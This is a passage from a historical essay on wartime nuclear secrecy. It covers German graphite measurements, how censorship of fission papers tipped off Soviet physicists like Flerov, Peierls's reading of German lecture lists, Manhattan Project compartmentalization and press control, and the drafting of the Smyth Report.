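Bothe had used too low a value for σₛ, which is in the denominator, so his absorption came out too high. Fermi used almost the same wrong value. Bothe made a larger error about boron, which absorbs neutrons about 240,000 times as strongly as carbon does, atom for atom. A colleague had tested a graphite sample and detected no boron. Bothe assumed that any boron present would stay in the ash when the graphite burned, but much of it escapes. A few months later Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found about seven boron atoms per million in Siemens graphite. Park and colleagues simulated pure carbon with Hanle's impurities added and got 7.7 again, so those impurities account for the discrepancy. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the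 best-known physicist in the German project, blamed air between Bothe's bricks, but just 1% of air would have raised the result to 17.7.

Park and colleagues conclude that Germany gave up graphite for sound practical reasons. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it already knew about the boron but still rejected carbon because it considered further purification practically impossible. Siemens had made its best graphite from American petroleum coke, and those imports had stopped in January 1940. Coke of every kind was scarce because steelmakers needed it. Hanle and his colleague Georg Joos had tried and failed to remove boron from graphite by heating it, and the chlorine process that does remove it dates from 1947. Heavy water also seemed better in theory because Höcker calculated that graphite would give only a tenth of the neutron multiplication for the same mass of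 uranium.

The American experience supports them. Park and colleagues think Fermi got his figure in April 1940 partly by luck, because errors in the experiment hid the effect of impurities. A repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. In January 1941, within two weeks of Bothe, Fermi also burned graphite and was equally puzzled to find less than half the expected boron in the ash. An unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which project physicists came across in the winter of 1941–42, made an American reactor possible. The following May a test assembly made with it reached k = 0.995, just short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The project then needed the highest wartime production priority to get some 250 tons of still purer graphite from the National Carbon company. The reactor started on 2 December 1942, more than two and a half years after the measurement that Pegram kept out of print.

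Publication would still have given the Germans useful information. If Bothe had read in 1940 that carbon's neutron absorption cross section was only 3 millibarns, he would have had good reason to suspect his sample. Halban and Kowarski, by then in Cambridge, also overestimated carbon's absorption, but their side could check the figure against Fermi's. Bothe could not, and he apparently never heard directly of Hanle's result. The German army's conclusion that purer carbon was practically impossible is also somewhat doubtful. Early in 1941 National Carbon told Szilard that boron-free graphite would take more research than it was willing to do, but the following year it was making graphite good enough for a reactor. German industry might have tried harder if German physicists had known that the Americans expected graphite to work.

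The censorship may have deprived the Germans of a reason to look for purer graphite in 1940, when they had the most time to find it. But to show that it kept them from building a graphite reactor, one would also have to show where they could have got the coke to make the graphite.

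## What the missing papers revealed to foreign readers

Breit's committee could keep fission papers out of the *Physical Review*, but readers could still notice that they were missing. Anyone with the back issues could see how much American physicists had published on fission up to mid-1940 and how little they published afterwards. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the change, correctly concluded that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin about it.

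### Flerov's letter

In 1940 Flerov was working in Leningrad under Igor Kurchatov, who would later lead the Soviet bomb project. Kurchatov asked him and Konstantin Petrzhak to study the neutrons coming from uranium. They used an ionization chamber, which detects the electric charge that fission fragments leave in a gas. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, they were surprised that the chamber still registered fissions after they removed the neutron source. They had discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without a neutron hitting it.

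They published the result in the *Physical Review* that year, and no American responded. A bookseller's blog, JF Ptak Science Books, quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of Kurchatov's, second-hand from a book by the American physicist Herbert York. Golovin said that "the complete lack of any American response" helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. But one unanswered paper is weak evidence, because good papers often go unanswered.

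The wider gap in publications revealed more. Rudolf Peierls described it in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project. By Holloway's account, Flerov discovered that American journals were no longer printing new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that there must be a secret project. A 2013 history from Flerov's old institute, Dyakov and Gurevich's *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet atomic project"), describes a narrower gap, saying that open publications on uranium disappeared from the middle of 1940. The American physicists' censorship began at that time.

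A specialist would have expected some of the missing papers. After McMillan and Abelson's letter on element 93, the obvious next step was to look for element 94, and a reader of the letter would have had good reason to wonder why nobody at Berkeley seemed to be following it up.

By the time Flerov raised the alarm, Soviet work on fission had almost stopped. After Germany invaded in June 1941, he joined the army, which sent him to train as an engineer for bombers. He got special permission to give a seminar in Kazan, where the main part of his institute had moved, and used it to argue for resuming the work. Isai Gurevich, a physicist who attended, remembered the case as "very serious and well-grounded". Flerov then sent Kurchatov a letter with pages of calculations and a sketch of an experimental bomb. When Kurchatov didn't answer, Flerov decided to write to Stalin.

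In his letter to Stalin, which Holloway dates to April 1942, Flerov proposed a meeting on nuclear research. The museum's profile quotes his warning, in translation, that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work in the Soviet Union.

The museum considers it unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, and Dyakov and Gurevich write that nobody knows what became of the originals of Flerov's letters to the government. But one of his letters did reach Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science at the State Defence Committee, Stalin's war cabinet. Kaftanov already knew about fission from a visit to Otto Hahn's laboratory in Berlin during the brief period of Soviet–German friendship.

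Flerov's own recall from the army came soon afterwards. On 5 June 1942 a government commission decided to bring back Flerov and other physicists, though it deferred his service only until the end of the year. Abram Ioffe, the director of the institute, pressed for his full release, and Flerov was back on the staff from 20 August. (The museum's profile puts his return in 1943, which is when he joined Kurchatov's new laboratory in Moscow.)

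### How much a silence tells

A journal can go quiet on a subject for many reasons, so the strength of Flerov's inference depends on how likely the silence would have been without a secret programme. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the Americans have a secret programme. If they have one, the reader thinks they would go silent with a probability of 90%. If they don't, the probability of silence is 10%, since physicists might have lost interest or moved to other work. On finding the journals silent, the reader should conclude that

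P(programme, given silence) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

Out of 100 such cases, 20 have a programme, and 18 of those go silent. The other 80 have none, and 8 of those go silent. So 18 of the 26 silent cases have a programme.

The ratio between the 90% and the 10% matters most. If silence were just as likely without a programme as with one, it would leave the reader's estimate at 20%.

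The fission papers had stopped in the middle of 1940, a year and a half before the United States entered the war, while the *Physical Review* kept publishing on other subjects. A general shortage of physicists is hard to accept as the reason, although by April 1942 it was an innocent explanation for some of the silence, because American physicists had gone into radar and other military work. Breit's committee withheld papers selectively, which was meant to spare harmless research but made the silence on fission easier to interpret.

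The silence suggested to Flerov that the Americans were working on uranium and took it seriously, but he could learn nothing from it about carbon, plutonium or how far they had got. He would have learned about carbon and plutonium from the withheld papers. His letter therefore shows that the censorship had a drawback, but not that it was a mistake. How serious the drawback was depends on what the Soviet government did because of the letter.

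### What the letter added to the spies' reports

Soviet intelligence had learned of foreign work on a uranium bomb before Flerov did. By October 1941, according to Dyakov and Gurevich, it had the text of one of the two reports of the MAUD Committee, the British body that had concluded such a bomb was feasible. Holloway writes that the source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Soviet agents recruited from Cambridge. The Soviets also had information about a German project.

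Historians generally give the spies more credit than Flerov. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's new interest in fission to intelligence reports. Peierls says more cautiously that it isn't clear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, says in its summary of a wartime letter by Kurchatov that Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943 after both prodding by his own scientists and reports from his spies.

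Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, feared that the spies' material from England was disinformation. Flerov's evidence was harder to fake, because British intelligence could conceivably have planted a document but could hardly have arranged for American physicists to stop publishing in their own journal for two years. With the same invented probabilities of silence as before, an official who trusted the stolen report and was already 90% sure of a programme would become about 99% sure on learning of the silence, which would hardly affect his decision. One who suspected a plant and was only 50% sure would become 90% sure. Flerov's argument could therefore have mattered to Beria, if he ever heard it.

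Flerov may also have been drawing attention to American work, which Moscow knew less about than British work. In October 1944 the state security chief Boris Merkulov (1944) wrote to Beria that important data on the start of American work had arrived in 1942 and 1943. His letter leaves it unclear how much Moscow had when Flerov wrote. Högselius and Klüppelberg, however, write that intelligence sources revealed both the British and the American efforts shortly after the German invasion.

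The Soviet government kept its intelligence from nearly all of its scientists. Before Stalin decided to go ahead, officials consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence. Kurchatov later read the British material but could not share it with his colleagues. Nearly everyone else in Soviet physics had only the journals as evidence of what the Americans were doing, so Flerov's observation probably mattered more to physicists than to the Kremlin.

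Open publication had also prompted appeals for a Soviet bomb. In February 1941 V. A. Maslov (1941) cited recent research papers, most of them foreign, in a letter urging the defence commissar, Marshal Timoshenko, to support work on atomic energy for military purposes. Maslov could say that the physics seemed to allow a chain reaction, and Flerov could add that the Americans appeared to be acting on it. Neither publishing nor staying silent in 1940 was therefore sure to leave Soviet scientists unconcerned.

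Neither the letter nor the spies got the Soviet Union to make a large effort during the war. The first official decisions came in May 1942 but led to organizational steps only at the end of the year, and Dyakov and Gurevich say real work began in the spring of 1943. Stalin authorized a crash programme only after Hiroshima. The American silence can plausibly be blamed for no more than a somewhat earlier start to a small project.

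### Peierls and the German lecture lists

Peierls had done the same kind of detective work on Germany, as he recalls in *Rudolf Peierls talks about working with intelligence officers*, an oral history excerpt from the American Institute of Physics. Early in the war, British intelligence asked him through an intermediary how to find out what the Germans were doing about atomic energy. He suggested checking whether the physicists likely to be involved were away from their universities or had many visitors, and he drew up a list that began with Heisenberg. The reply was that it was peculiar he should mention Heisenberg, who had lectured in Cambridge in 1939, because there was no record that he had ever left Britain. Peierls was horrified. British intelligence later improved, but he decided to do some of the work himself from publications.

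Once the war began, most German work on chain reactions went into secret reports, although Hahn and others still published on fission products. Peierls couldn't learn much from the missing papers, because a government might withhold such work whether it had a huge bomb project or none. He needed evidence about where the physicists were, and he found it in the *Physikalische Zeitschrift*, a German journal that listed the physics lectures at each German university every semester. Peierls thought the lists trustworthy ("you can't fake that") because people at a university would notice if it advertised a lecturer who wasn't there. The lists showed practically all the German physicists in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects.

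Heisenberg wasn't lecturing, apart from a formal lecture, in Vienna as Peierls remembered it, that contained nothing new. A student at Leipzig, Heisenberg's university, published what was obviously a thesis on a subject that would have interested Heisenberg, but thanked another professor, Friedrich Hund, for his help. Peierls concluded that Heisenberg "was up to something". Peierls also looked at who was writing summaries of papers on nuclear physics and isotope separation for an abstracting journal. From these names, which included Karl Wirtz, he compiled a list of people who were probably involved, though he later said it was incomplete.

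His main impression was that Germany had "some mild work going on, but no crash program", and he was right. Soviet scientists who went to Germany in 1945 to investigate also found that the German project had not advanced far.

Peierls's method could measure roughly how many physicists had left their normal work, which Flerov's could not. It would have been less reliable against a project that employed few well-known physicists or let its staff go on teaching. It would also have worked well against the Allies. Peierls remarks that a similar list for Britain or the United States would have looked very different, though not only because of atomic energy. An observer in Berlin with American lecture lists could have seen that many physicists were leaving their universities, but would have had trouble telling which of them worked on the bomb and which on radar.

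### Making a silence less informative

A government or a group of scientists can weaken such inferences in several ways, each of which changes one probability in the example. The numbers below are also invented, and the reader again starts at 20%.

| Policy | Silence if there is a programme | Silence if there is none | Belief on finding silence | Belief on finding papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
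| Abrupt stop on one subject | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |
| Stop across many subjects | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Harmless papers continue | 30% | 10% | 43% | 16% |

A broad ban on publication makes silence common even where there is nothing to hide, but it also holds up research that is of no use to an enemy. The German restrictions worked roughly like this, and the outbreak of war gave an obvious reason for them. War can make even a conspicuous gap seem ordinary. In 1941 the Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton published the first part of a review of fission in a Soviet journal and submitted the second, which contained a correct estimate of the critical mass. The second part did not appear until 1983, with its figures numbered on from the first. A foreign reader might have noticed that half the review was missing, but with the German army advancing on Moscow, he would have had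 little reason to suspect secrecy.

A country with a secret programme can avoid a telltale silence by continuing to publish harmless papers. These have to be on the sensitive subject, preferably by the same people as before, since papers on other subjects only make the gap stand out. They also have to be good. If Heisenberg meant his lecture to reassure, it failed because Peierls could tell that the material was old. Writing such papers takes time from the people the secret project needs most. New papers also reassure a reader less if he knows about the policy. In the table, finding papers lowers his estimate of the chance of a programme from 20% to only 16%, whereas it would have fallen to 3% if he had expected any programme to go silent.

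A gradual withdrawal spreads the evidence over time. Suppose the number of papers falls slightly every three months, and each fall is 50% likely with a programme and 40% likely without one. After the first fall, the reader's belief in a programme rises only from 20% to 24%, a change he might easily dismiss. But if he treats each fall as independent evidence, his belief reaches 38% after a year and 70% after two and a half years, about the level it reached immediately after the abrupt stop. So a gradual withdrawal mainly delays his conclusion, by letting some papers through in the meantime. In 1940 that could have meant printing the carbon measurement or Turner's paper on plutonium, and a foreign physicist would have learned more from either than from the silence.

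The least visible way to keep research secret is to withhold it before anyone expects to see it. Nobody abroad missed Szilard's secret patent in the 1930s, because there was no regular flow of papers on chain reactions. By 1940 fission research could no longer be withheld unnoticed, because physicists had been publishing many papers on it for more than a year. Enforcement can also give a secret away, as when a government goes to court to stop a publication and so confirms that it contains something worth hiding. Breit's committee avoided this by dealing privately with editors and authors, but it could do nothing about the issues already in libraries.

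## Compartmentalization and press control in the Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945

Breit's committee controlled publication but had no way to guard factories. In early 1942 the leaders of the American uranium programme decided to hand it over to the Army, partly because they thought the Army best able to keep it secret, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. That March President Roosevelt approved the transfer in a note to Vannevar Bush, head of the government's wartime research office, and asked for "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, writes that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project.

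### What each worker could know

The Army's main method of keeping secrets was compartmentalization, which General Groves called "the very heart of security". Under his rule, each worker learned "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". Groves thought this also made people more efficient because they had to "stick to their knitting". Rank did not entitle anyone to information. Employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work.

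Bush's office had applied compartmentalization mainly to research, but the Army extended it to nearly everything, including purchasing. Officials divided the blueprints of the production plants so that no one person saw much of the whole. They told manufacturers not to make and assemble an item in the same place, and plant managers split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and its product, and warned them that they were being told even this much only to help them do their jobs.

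The main sites were far apart, in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico, and nobody could travel between them without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. Censors read the mail at Los Alamos. In documents, Los Alamos was "Site Y", plutonium was "94" and the physicist Arthur Compton was "A. H. Comas". Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, was "Nicholas Baker". The agents who secretly followed him reported that he and his son were so absent-minded that one agent had to save them from being hit by a car.

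Groves's staff had to maintain secrecy across an enormous and constantly changing workforce. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, used the project's personnel records to show that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month. Wellerstein estimates that the project had hired about 485,000 people by August 1945, or roughly one American in 250. If each hire was a different person, at least 360,000 of them must have left before the bomb fell on Hiroshima.

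Shapin reports that Wellerstein guesses perhaps 1% of the employees knew before Hiroshima that the goal was an atomic weapon. That would be about 1,250 people at the peak. If the guess is right, it helps explain how the project kept its secret even though so many workers left. A carpenter who quit Hanford could describe a huge building site in the desert but could not reveal that it was for making plutonium.

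In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton, one of the main scientists working on fission, because he had signed petitions it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy. He argued that people were already speculating about the subject in print, and that a scientist who might be a security risk posed less risk inside the project, under a secrecy oath and observation, than outside it. He thought the government might eventually have to take in practically every American physicist who knew the field.

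Groves made a similar choice about Oppenheimer, whose wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. In June 1943 an Army counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party. The following month Groves ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared "irrespective of the information which you have", because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Both decisions put speed ahead of security, which Groves later acknowledged was his policy.

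The project also filed secret patent applications, as Szilard had done in 1934, but its aim was government ownership of the inventions, so that no employee or contractor could later claim them. The Patent Office could keep applications secret in wartime. They still fitted awkwardly with compartmentalization, because each had to explain in one document how an invention worked. After the war, a committee wrote the first general rules for releasing wartime research. Quist records in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that the committee listed harm to the government's "patent position" as a reason to withhold research.

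### Congress and the vice-president

Groves applied his rule to Congress too. Wellerstein explains that the project's leaders feared Congress more than Germany in one respect. Congress could have cut off the money or forced a public debate, whereas the Germans probably couldn't have stopped the bomb even if they had learned of it.

At first the War Department paid for the work out of a general Army engineering budget. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide without help from Congress. On 18 February Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall met House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two House party leaders. In June Stimson and Bush briefed four senators. All seven legislators promised to get the money approved without saying what it was for, and most other members accepted their word that the work was necessary.

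In February 1945 Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, wrote to Secretary of War Henry Stimson that he had heard the project involved "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would keep Berlin burning for a year. He threatened to oppose the budget and repeat the rumours in public. Stimson and another congressman talked him out of it by promising him a visit to the Tennessee plants, where he spent two days in May with four colleagues.

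As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated war spending, and he tried to look into the project's plants. Roosevelt did not tell him about the bomb even when Truman became vice-president in January 1945. Roebke (2021) writes in *To the Grave* that Truman learned of it 12 days after becoming president that April, by which time Stalin already knew more about it than he did. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said that as far as he knew, Truman had known nothing until he took office.

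### The press code of June 1943

American newspapers and broadcasters already followed a voluntary code drawn up by the Office of Censorship, a civilian wartime agency. When Bush proposed in February 1943 to add atomic energy to the list of subjects to avoid, Groves and the head of Army intelligence feared it would do more harm than good. They had some reason to worry, since the request would alert every editor who received it. Nathaniel Howard, a former newspaper editor at the Office, persuaded them there was no other way to control the press.

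On 28 June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, atom smashing or atomic fission, or the military use of heavy water, cyclotrons and radioactive materials. The request also listed several elements, including uranium and thorium. Others, such as ytterbium and hafnium, had no obvious use in a bomb and made the list a little harder to interpret.

The Office advised against complete silence near the big plants. At Hanford the Army was moving people off their land and fighting some of them in court, and local papers would have attracted attention by ignoring the removals. Groves therefore let them print news of local interest as long as they didn't reveal what the land was for or connect Hanford with the other sites. At Los Alamos, which was isolated and under military administration, he tried to keep everything out of the press. His staff eventually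 checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for violations.

Information got out anyway. The project's official history, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, records more than 1,500 investigations of "loose talk" or leaked information from September 1943 on. Most of these leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, several Protestant ministers in the South preached sermons contrasting the energy in uranium-235 with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the idea to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

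Late in 1943 a *Washington Post* columnist reported that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. At about the same time, Tennessee newspapers quoted the head of the state's draft system as saying that a weapon that might end the war was being produced there in secret. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

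Wellerstein (2013) ranks a *Cleveland Press* article of 13 March 1944 first in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*. John Raper wrote it after hearing about Los Alamos on holiday in New Mexico. He named the place and its scientific director, Oppenheimer, described the guards, and wrote that no mechanic was allowed to finish a piece of work. He also reported local rumours of explosions, poison gas and a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Groves prevented any follow-up and considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

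Groves thought a radio programme could have done the most damage. In a passage of his memoir reposted in Isegoria's *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source*, he recalls that a network newsman, broadcasting from a small affiliated station, read a script on the possibility of an atomic explosion. Apparently nobody at the station had checked it against the code.

As far as anyone has found, Germany and Japan drew no conclusions from these reports. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck. The clues were good enough for an informed reader. Seven Indian scientists who toured the United States early in 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. When alarmed security officers tried to find out who had told them about it, the scientists said they had worked it out for themselves, as any technical person could.

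### "Deadline"

The security officers were already dealing with another suspected leak when Raper's article appeared. The March 1944 issue of *Astounding Science-Fiction* carried "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill in which an agent of the Seilla is sent to destroy an atomic bomb belonging to the Sixa. (The names are "Allies" and "Axis" backwards.) The agent explains at length how such a bomb would work. Benford (1995) writes in *Old Legends* that Cartmill's bomb would have failed, but that he was right that the key problem was separating the uranium-235.

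According to Flying Cars and Food Pills, Arthur Riley of the Counter-Intelligence Corps visited the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, unannounced at his office on 8 March. *The Astounding Investigation* (Berger, 1984) reconstructs the case from the security files. Campbell took full responsibility for the story. By 10 March project headquarters had asked its Berkeley office to investigate Cartmill, who lived in California, and agents began watching his mailbox. They recorded a letter from Campbell that arrived just after Riley interviewed him in New York. In a passage quoted by the Lyncean Group, Cartmill said he had taken most of the technical material directly from Campbell's letters and the rest from his general knowledge.

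Campbell convinced the investigators that everything in the story came from public libraries, and the SF Encyclopedia's *Cartmill, Cleve* confirms that it did. Physicists had published openly on fission until 1940, and the press code could not withdraw what they had written. The investigators could not tell from the story alone whether Cartmill had read old journals or talked to somebody at Los Alamos, so they had to spend time finding out.

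### Open discussion at Los Alamos

Groves's rule was hardest to apply to research, because nobody can say in advance which fact will solve a problem. Larger teams make it easier to solve problems, but they also expose more of the work to a spy. Suppose a laboratory of 100 people is split into ten closed teams of ten, and solving a problem takes two facts, each known to a different person. If those two people are a random pair, the chance that they are on the same team is 9 in 99, or about 9%, and a spy in one team sees a tenth of the work. With five teams of twenty, the chance rises to about 19%, but a spy sees a fifth of the work.

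In December 1942, Compton proposed exempting more "responsible persons" from compartmentalization so that they could connect separate parts of the work. Oppenheimer went further at Los Alamos. He told Groves that the work would not progress unless scientists could talk freely across specialities, and he set up regular colloquia where the leaders of the research divisions shared their problems and results. In a memorandum of 21 June 1943, he tried to find a compromise between Groves's policy and the complete openness that most of the scientists wanted.

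Groves accepted the colloquia but limited this openness to Los Alamos. That same month he, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on what information Los Alamos could exchange with the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Compton directed work on reactors. The information had to help both laboratories and pass through people named in the agreement. The agreement barred exchanges about production reactors, weapons or schedules. Groves's scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, worried that the rules might be too strict, and Oppenheimer and Edward Teller soon complained of poor contact with the other sites.

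Los Alamos was more open than the rest of the project, but the physicist Edward Condon still found its security policy too restrictive. He left after about a month, saying that the policy meant attempting "an extremely difficult job with three hands tied behind your back".

### The uranium solutions at Oak Ridge

Richard Feynman, then a young theoretical physicist at Los Alamos, later described in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* how compartmentalization had created a danger at Oak Ridge. The workers there who handled enriched uranium did not know what it was for, or that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Such a reaction could have killed people nearby with radiation, though it would not have exploded like a bomb.

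Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, noticed the problem on a visit when he saw workers moving uranium dissolved in water. By Feynman's account, the senior Army people knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and assumed that smaller amounts were safe. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes a chain reaction possible with much less uranium. Physicists at Los Alamos worked out which arrangements were dangerous, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain.

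Oppenheimer expected the Army to object to Feynman telling the plant's staff anything about neutrons. He told Feynman to answer that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the process worked. The officer in charge thought for a few minutes and agreed. Feynman explained the process, and the engineers changed the plant.

This is Feynman's own story, polished by retelling, but it shows a real weakness in Groves's rule. The workers needed to know about the hazard to do their jobs, so under the rule as Groves stated it, they should have been told. But the officers who decided what workers needed to know were unaware of the hazard themselves, because the people who understood it were at another site.

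### Whether the rule delayed the bomb

After the war Szilard told a congressional committee that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb. He said the Americans had failed to realize that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a weapon because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Otherwise, he said, "We could have had it eighteen months earlier." Groves, however, claimed that compartmentalization had made the project more efficient.

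Groves and Szilard were not impartial witnesses. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Groves called Szilard "a distinct menace to our success" because of his influence on Wigner. Szilard had himself campaigned to stop publication of fission research, but he had always wanted physicists in the cooperating laboratories to share their manuscripts. He could therefore consistently favour secrecy towards Germany and oppose it between colleagues.

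Szilard's example concerns the period before Groves took over. Frisch and Peierls saw in March 1940 that a uranium-235 bomb might be practical, but American leaders were not convinced until the second half of 1941, a gap about as long as the eighteen-month delay Szilard claimed. Secrecy probably caused some of it, since the American uranium committee had been under orders to compartmentalize its work from June 1940. But few people anywhere had thought to ask the question that Frisch and Peierls asked, and freer discussion would only have made it more likely that an American would ask it. An earlier answer would also have saved eighteen months only if the government had been willing to pay for the factories before the United States entered the war. Szilard's figure is therefore best read as an upper limit.

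Groves's claim is difficult to test because there was no second Manhattan Project without his rule. The speed of the work doesn't settle the question, since Los Alamos, which had the most open discussion, was also fast. His case is strongest for construction and routine plant work, where people could do their jobs well without knowing the purpose. These people made up most of the workforce, and *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical parts of the project. Szilard's case is strongest for research. In September 1945 James Franck, a physicist who had worked on the project, admitted that the Army officers had had to be unrelenting about secrecy, but called the resulting waste of talent and loss of time a "stiff price".

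When British officials and scientists arrived in late 1942, many thought compartmentalization had already gone too far for efficient work. They soon found that the Americans were also using it as an excuse to withhold information from an ally.

The rule worked well against Germany, as far as anyone knows. Groves's officers found no German espionage against the project, but they did find people passing information to the Soviet Union from the laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, and had them dismissed. The project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial loss. Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, were passing information from Los Alamos, where Groves's officers discovered none of the spying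 until after the war. Compartmentalization could do little about Fuchs, who needed to know a great deal about the bomb to do his job.

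## The Smyth Report and the first rules for release, 1945 to 1946

Groves's officers spent three years hiding the atomic bomb project. On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the Army gave reporters a technical history of the project, about two hundred pages long. In *The Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2017) writes that he knows of no other secret weapon whose history came out within days of its first use.

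Henry Smyth, chairman of physics at Princeton, wrote the report. The book edition was titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, but most people called it the Smyth Report. The intended title, "Atomic Bombs", seemed too sensitive to print in advance, so Groves's staff were supposed to stamp it in red on each copy at the last moment. They forgot in the rush, and the public copies carried only a long subtitle.

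### A line for half a million people

Bush and the chemist James Conant, who helped oversee the project from Washington, were discussing a public history by March 1944, and Groves asked Smyth to write it that April. In his preface, Smyth justified publishing it by arguing that citizens could decide policy wisely only if they were informed, and that the country had many engineers and scientists who could explain atomic bombs to everyone else.

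Groves wanted the report in order to protect the remaining secrets. About half a million people had worked on the project, and once the news broke, reporters would question them and many would want to talk. Compartmentalization had left most of them unable to judge which parts of their work were sensitive. An employee could talk about his work if it was in the report, and otherwise had to assume it was still secret. Groves wrote in the foreword, which OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* quotes, that anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without permission faced "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

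Groves also asked Smyth to name more people. He feared that scientists and contractors who felt cheated of credit would seek it after the war and give away secrets in the process (Wellerstein 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*).

### The tests for inclusion

Smyth recalled in a piece published by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, that the plan was to make the first draft very complete and cut it later. He started cutting before anybody gave him rules. When he sent Oppenheimer a draft chapter on Los Alamos in February 1945, he had already dropped nearly all the numerical constants. But he included a criticism of the choice of site because he thought somebody should record that such opinions existed, though he expected the censors to remove it.

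The written rules are in a 21 May 1945 letter from Groves to Smyth. Quist credits them to Smyth and Richard Tolman, though Groves remembered drawing them up himself.

| Group | First test | Alternative test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | The item is important for understanding the project as a whole | It is of true scientific interest and likely to help American scientists |
| II | Competent scientists generally know it already | They could deduce or guess it from what they know and from the project's success |
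| III | It has no real bearing on producing atomic bombs | Fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year |

The letter joins the groups as "I and II or III", which is ambiguous. Quist takes it to mean that an item had to pass one test in every group. Wellerstein and Shapin describe the second and third groups as alternatives, and this looser reading fits the published text better. For example, Smyth reported that gaseous diffusion had worked as a method of enrichment. That fact mattered for producing bombs, and no college laboratory could have established it in a year, but a competent scientist might have guessed it. By the end of July someone had tightened the guessing test by changing "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced".

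Under the college-laboratory test, the Army didn't think a fact worth hiding if a rival could get it with fifteen person-years of work. The tests were weak because they judged each item separately, while a foreign reader got all the released items at once, including a list of production methods that had succeeded. Groves worried about details and thought the broad picture would soon come out in the newspapers anyway. Critics at the time objected that the broad picture was the valuable part, since a country that knew which methods worked would work out the details as it went.

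### Physics in, chemistry and engineering out

Smyth could keep the basic nuclear physics, the administrative history and the general principles of reactors and enrichment. He could state the problem of designing a bomb but not the approaches to solving it. He also had to omit most of the metallurgy, much of the chemistry and the practical engineering of the plants. The chapter on Los Alamos more or less stops in April 1943, when the laboratory was just starting work. Oppenheimer disliked the draft and sent a long list of corrections, almost all to passages that the censors later cut. Hanford, which had used a fifth of the project's resources, got very little space.

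Groves cut the metallurgy and chemistry because an average scientist would find the work extremely difficult without supplies he couldn't get. This follows the logic of the college-laboratory test, since the physics that went into print was easy for others to repeat.

The published story was therefore mostly about physicists. But in August 1944 the physics divisions at Los Alamos had about 20% of the staff, compared with 22% in chemistry and 28% in engineering and ordnance. For years after publication, Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists.

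Historians disagree about why the Smyth Report emphasized physics over chemistry. Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose 2008 dissertation is the first serious study of the report, blames both the security rules and Smyth's own view of which science was interesting. Wellerstein agrees, and thinks people underrate the second cause, because physicists ran most of the project and saw fission as central to it. In 2017 the historian Jimena Canales proposed in *The Atlantic* that officials played down chemistry so that the public wouldn't associate the bomb with poison gas. Wellerstein objects that the many surviving drafts and letters contain no mention of such a motive. Officials did worry about the comparison after Japanese reports of radiation sickness, but those came in late August, and the text was final by 31 July.

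The report's emphasis on physics made it easy to think of "the secret" as something a scientist could write down, although the physics was the part the Army had judged safe to publish. Some politicians understood this. Churchill told the House of Commons in November 1945 that the Americans should protect their practical production methods, and that sharing these would not be a matter of scientists or diplomats "sending over formulas".

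### The last debate

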